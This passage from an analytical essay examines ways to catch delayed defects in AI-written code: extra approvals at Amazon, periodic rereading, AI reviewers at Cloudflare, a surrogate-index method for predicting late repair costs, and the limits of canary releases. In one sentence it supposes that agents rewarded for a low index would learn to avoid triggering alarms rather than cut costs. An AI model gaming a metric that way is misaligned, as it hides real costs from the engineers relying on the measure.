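Reports of the response conflict too. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites the Financial Times as saying that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV describes a temporary 90-day reset for about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change, more documentation and automated checks. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be true if the reset applied to everyone who changed those systems, whether or not they used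 AI.

More approval might have helped on 5 March, since the internal documents reportedly give the cause as a change that someone deployed without formal documentation and approval. It would probably have helped less with the wiki, because a second engineer who didn't know the page was outdated could have accepted the same advice.

Amazon says its systems let an engineering team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Staged release addresses that problem even if nobody recognises the bad advice. The reports do not compare failure rates before and after the reset, so they cannot show whether the extra approval worked.

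### Rereading old code

The company could also have a person or an AI system reread accepted code every three months. A reader who notices a defect on the first reread would catch it an average of a month and a half after acceptance, if it was there from the start. The reader can also see things that did not exist at the original review, such as the refund feature.

There is some evidence that AI models can find very old defects. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic describes security flaws that its model found in widely used software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, came from a 2003 mistake that became exploitable only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. To catch it then, a reviewer would have had to notice how the reorganisation affected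 seven-year-old code.

This is a developer's account of its own model, and it covers a kind of defect that rereading is well suited to catch. A security researcher can often confirm a flaw by finding an input that crashes the program. A program that charges a customer thirty-one dollars a month instead of thirty doesn't crash, so the reader has to know the correct price to notice the error. Flaws also still have to be fixed after they are found, and over 99% of those the model had found were unpatched when Anthropic published its account.

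AI reviewers can also check code before it merges. Cloudflare uses them to enforce engineering rules across all its code, and a possible violation leads to an extra human review. One rule forbids a programming shortcut that stops a program when it meets an unexpected value, which was part of the November failure. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both outages before the code merged. That is plausible, but it is easy to write a rule that catches a known failure, so this tells us less about whether the rules would prevent the next outage.

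Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February, caused by work in the same safety programme (Cloudflare, 2026). Engineers had automated the manual task of removing blocks of internet addresses at customers' request, and the automated job contained a faulty query. The programme was still under way, so the outage does not test the finished rules, but it does show that a measure meant to prevent delayed failures can cause one.

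The best evidence from ordinary use is still that the share of reverts stayed flat at the company that He and colleagues studied, but this finding cannot show how many slow defects the AI reviewers there caught.

Better AI reviewers should catch some of the consequences that a checkpoint misses. They can read the whole diff without tiring and try many dates and inputs. With access to the full repository and the company's other systems, they could also find the forecasting program that still multiplies customers by thirty dollars. But they could not inspect things that did not exist yet, such as the refund feature.

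How much a second reviewer adds also depends on whether both reviewers miss the same defects. If the engineer and the AI reviewer each miss 30% of serious defects, and their mistakes are independent, 9% get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, 30% do. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may well share its assumption that a month has thirty days.

### Predicting late costs from early signals

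Instead of waiting a year, the company could try to predict a change's later costs from its first few weeks. Economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for this kind of problem in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They combine several early measures into a single prediction of the long-run outcome:

index(*s*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*]

*Y* is the long-run outcome and *S* stands for the early measures. The right-hand side is the average long-run outcome in older cases whose early measures had the value *s*. The full method also takes background characteristics into account. The estimated effect of a new treatment is then

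E[index(*S*) | treated] − E[index(*S*) | untreated].

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They could have used employment rates from the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

For code, the treatment could be having an agent write a change instead of a person, and the long-run outcome could be the hours of repair the change needs within a year. Suppose a company has year-long repair records only for changes that people wrote. Changes that set off an alarm in their first week needed an average of 20 hours of repair, and the others needed 2. Among new changes, 10% of those by people and 5% of those by agents set off an early alarm. The predicted repair time is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 hours for a person's change and 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 hours for an agent's.

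Suppose that agents' changes also contain date mistakes that set off no alarm in the first week but later take up an average of 3 hours per change.

| Author of the change | Early alarms | Predicted repair | Repair caused by date mistakes | Actual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 3.8 hours | 0 | 3.8 hours |
| Agent | 5% | 2.9 hours | 3 hours | 5.9 hours |

The index predicts that agents' changes will need 0.9 fewer hours of repair, but they need 2.1 more. The index is wrong because it assumes that who wrote a change affects later repair time only through the early measures. If that were true, knowing who wrote a change would not help predict its repair time once the company knew whether it had set off an early alarm. It does help, because the date mistakes add repair time without affecting the early measures.

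For the method to work, the two groups of changes must also be comparable, which they are not if agents get easier tasks and nobody adjusts for it. Early alarms must also still predict later costs as they did in the older records.

Adding early measures to the index can help. For example, if the company runs each new change through a simulated year of dates, the mistakes show up in the first week and can be counted. Athey and colleagues also give ways to test the main assumption and bound the estimate's error. The most direct test is to wait a year for some changes and compare the predicted cost with the real one, but by then the company may have replaced the agent. Rewarding agents for a low index would encourage them to avoid setting off alarms rather than reduce the costs.

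### The limits of later checks

Faster merging leaves less time to watch each change. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can make each other's results harder to interpret. A company that releases eight times a day can then give each canary up to three hours. If it releases 3.1 times as often, matching the growth in monthly volume at the company He and colleagues studied, each canary gets about 58 minutes. It could keep the three hours by bundling changes, but then any of several changes could have caused a failure. Amazon Web Services keeps the bundles small by letting new changes enter the early stages while older ones are still moving through the later ones.

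Failures that appear later are harder to trace. If the company merges 20 changes a day and a fault appears after 45 days, any of 900 changes could have caused it. When engineers can reproduce the fault at will, they can test the version halfway through and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. This search doesn't work well for a race condition that appears only occasionally. It can also lead to the wrong change. The first version that produces a refund of minus one dollar is the one that added refunds, but the mistake is in the function from two weeks earlier.

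Attribution is also a problem for statistics on failures after release. O'Reilly (2026) gives a second-hand figure from the analytics company Faros AI that production incidents per merged pull request are more than three times as high as where AI adoption is low. A ratio of incidents to merges does not show that the AI-written changes caused the incidents.

Waiting can also do harm. If the company had held back the April fix until after 31 May, customers who cancelled would have kept paying for the whole month, which was the complaint the fix was meant to address. A waiting period is hardest to keep when a change is urgent. Cloudflare's December outage began with a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Amazon Web Services allows shorter waits for urgent changes, but only after very experienced engineers have examined the change, its urgency and its risks,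 and only with people actively watching the release.

Some effects can't be undone by the time a later check could find them. Nobody can unsend the forty test emails or take back data that a thief has copied. The company has to limit these actions before they happen, for example by giving the test environment no way to send email. Sometimes it can also delay the permanent effect, such as by hiding a deleted customer record for thirty days before erasing it, so that someone has time to notice a mistake and restore the record.
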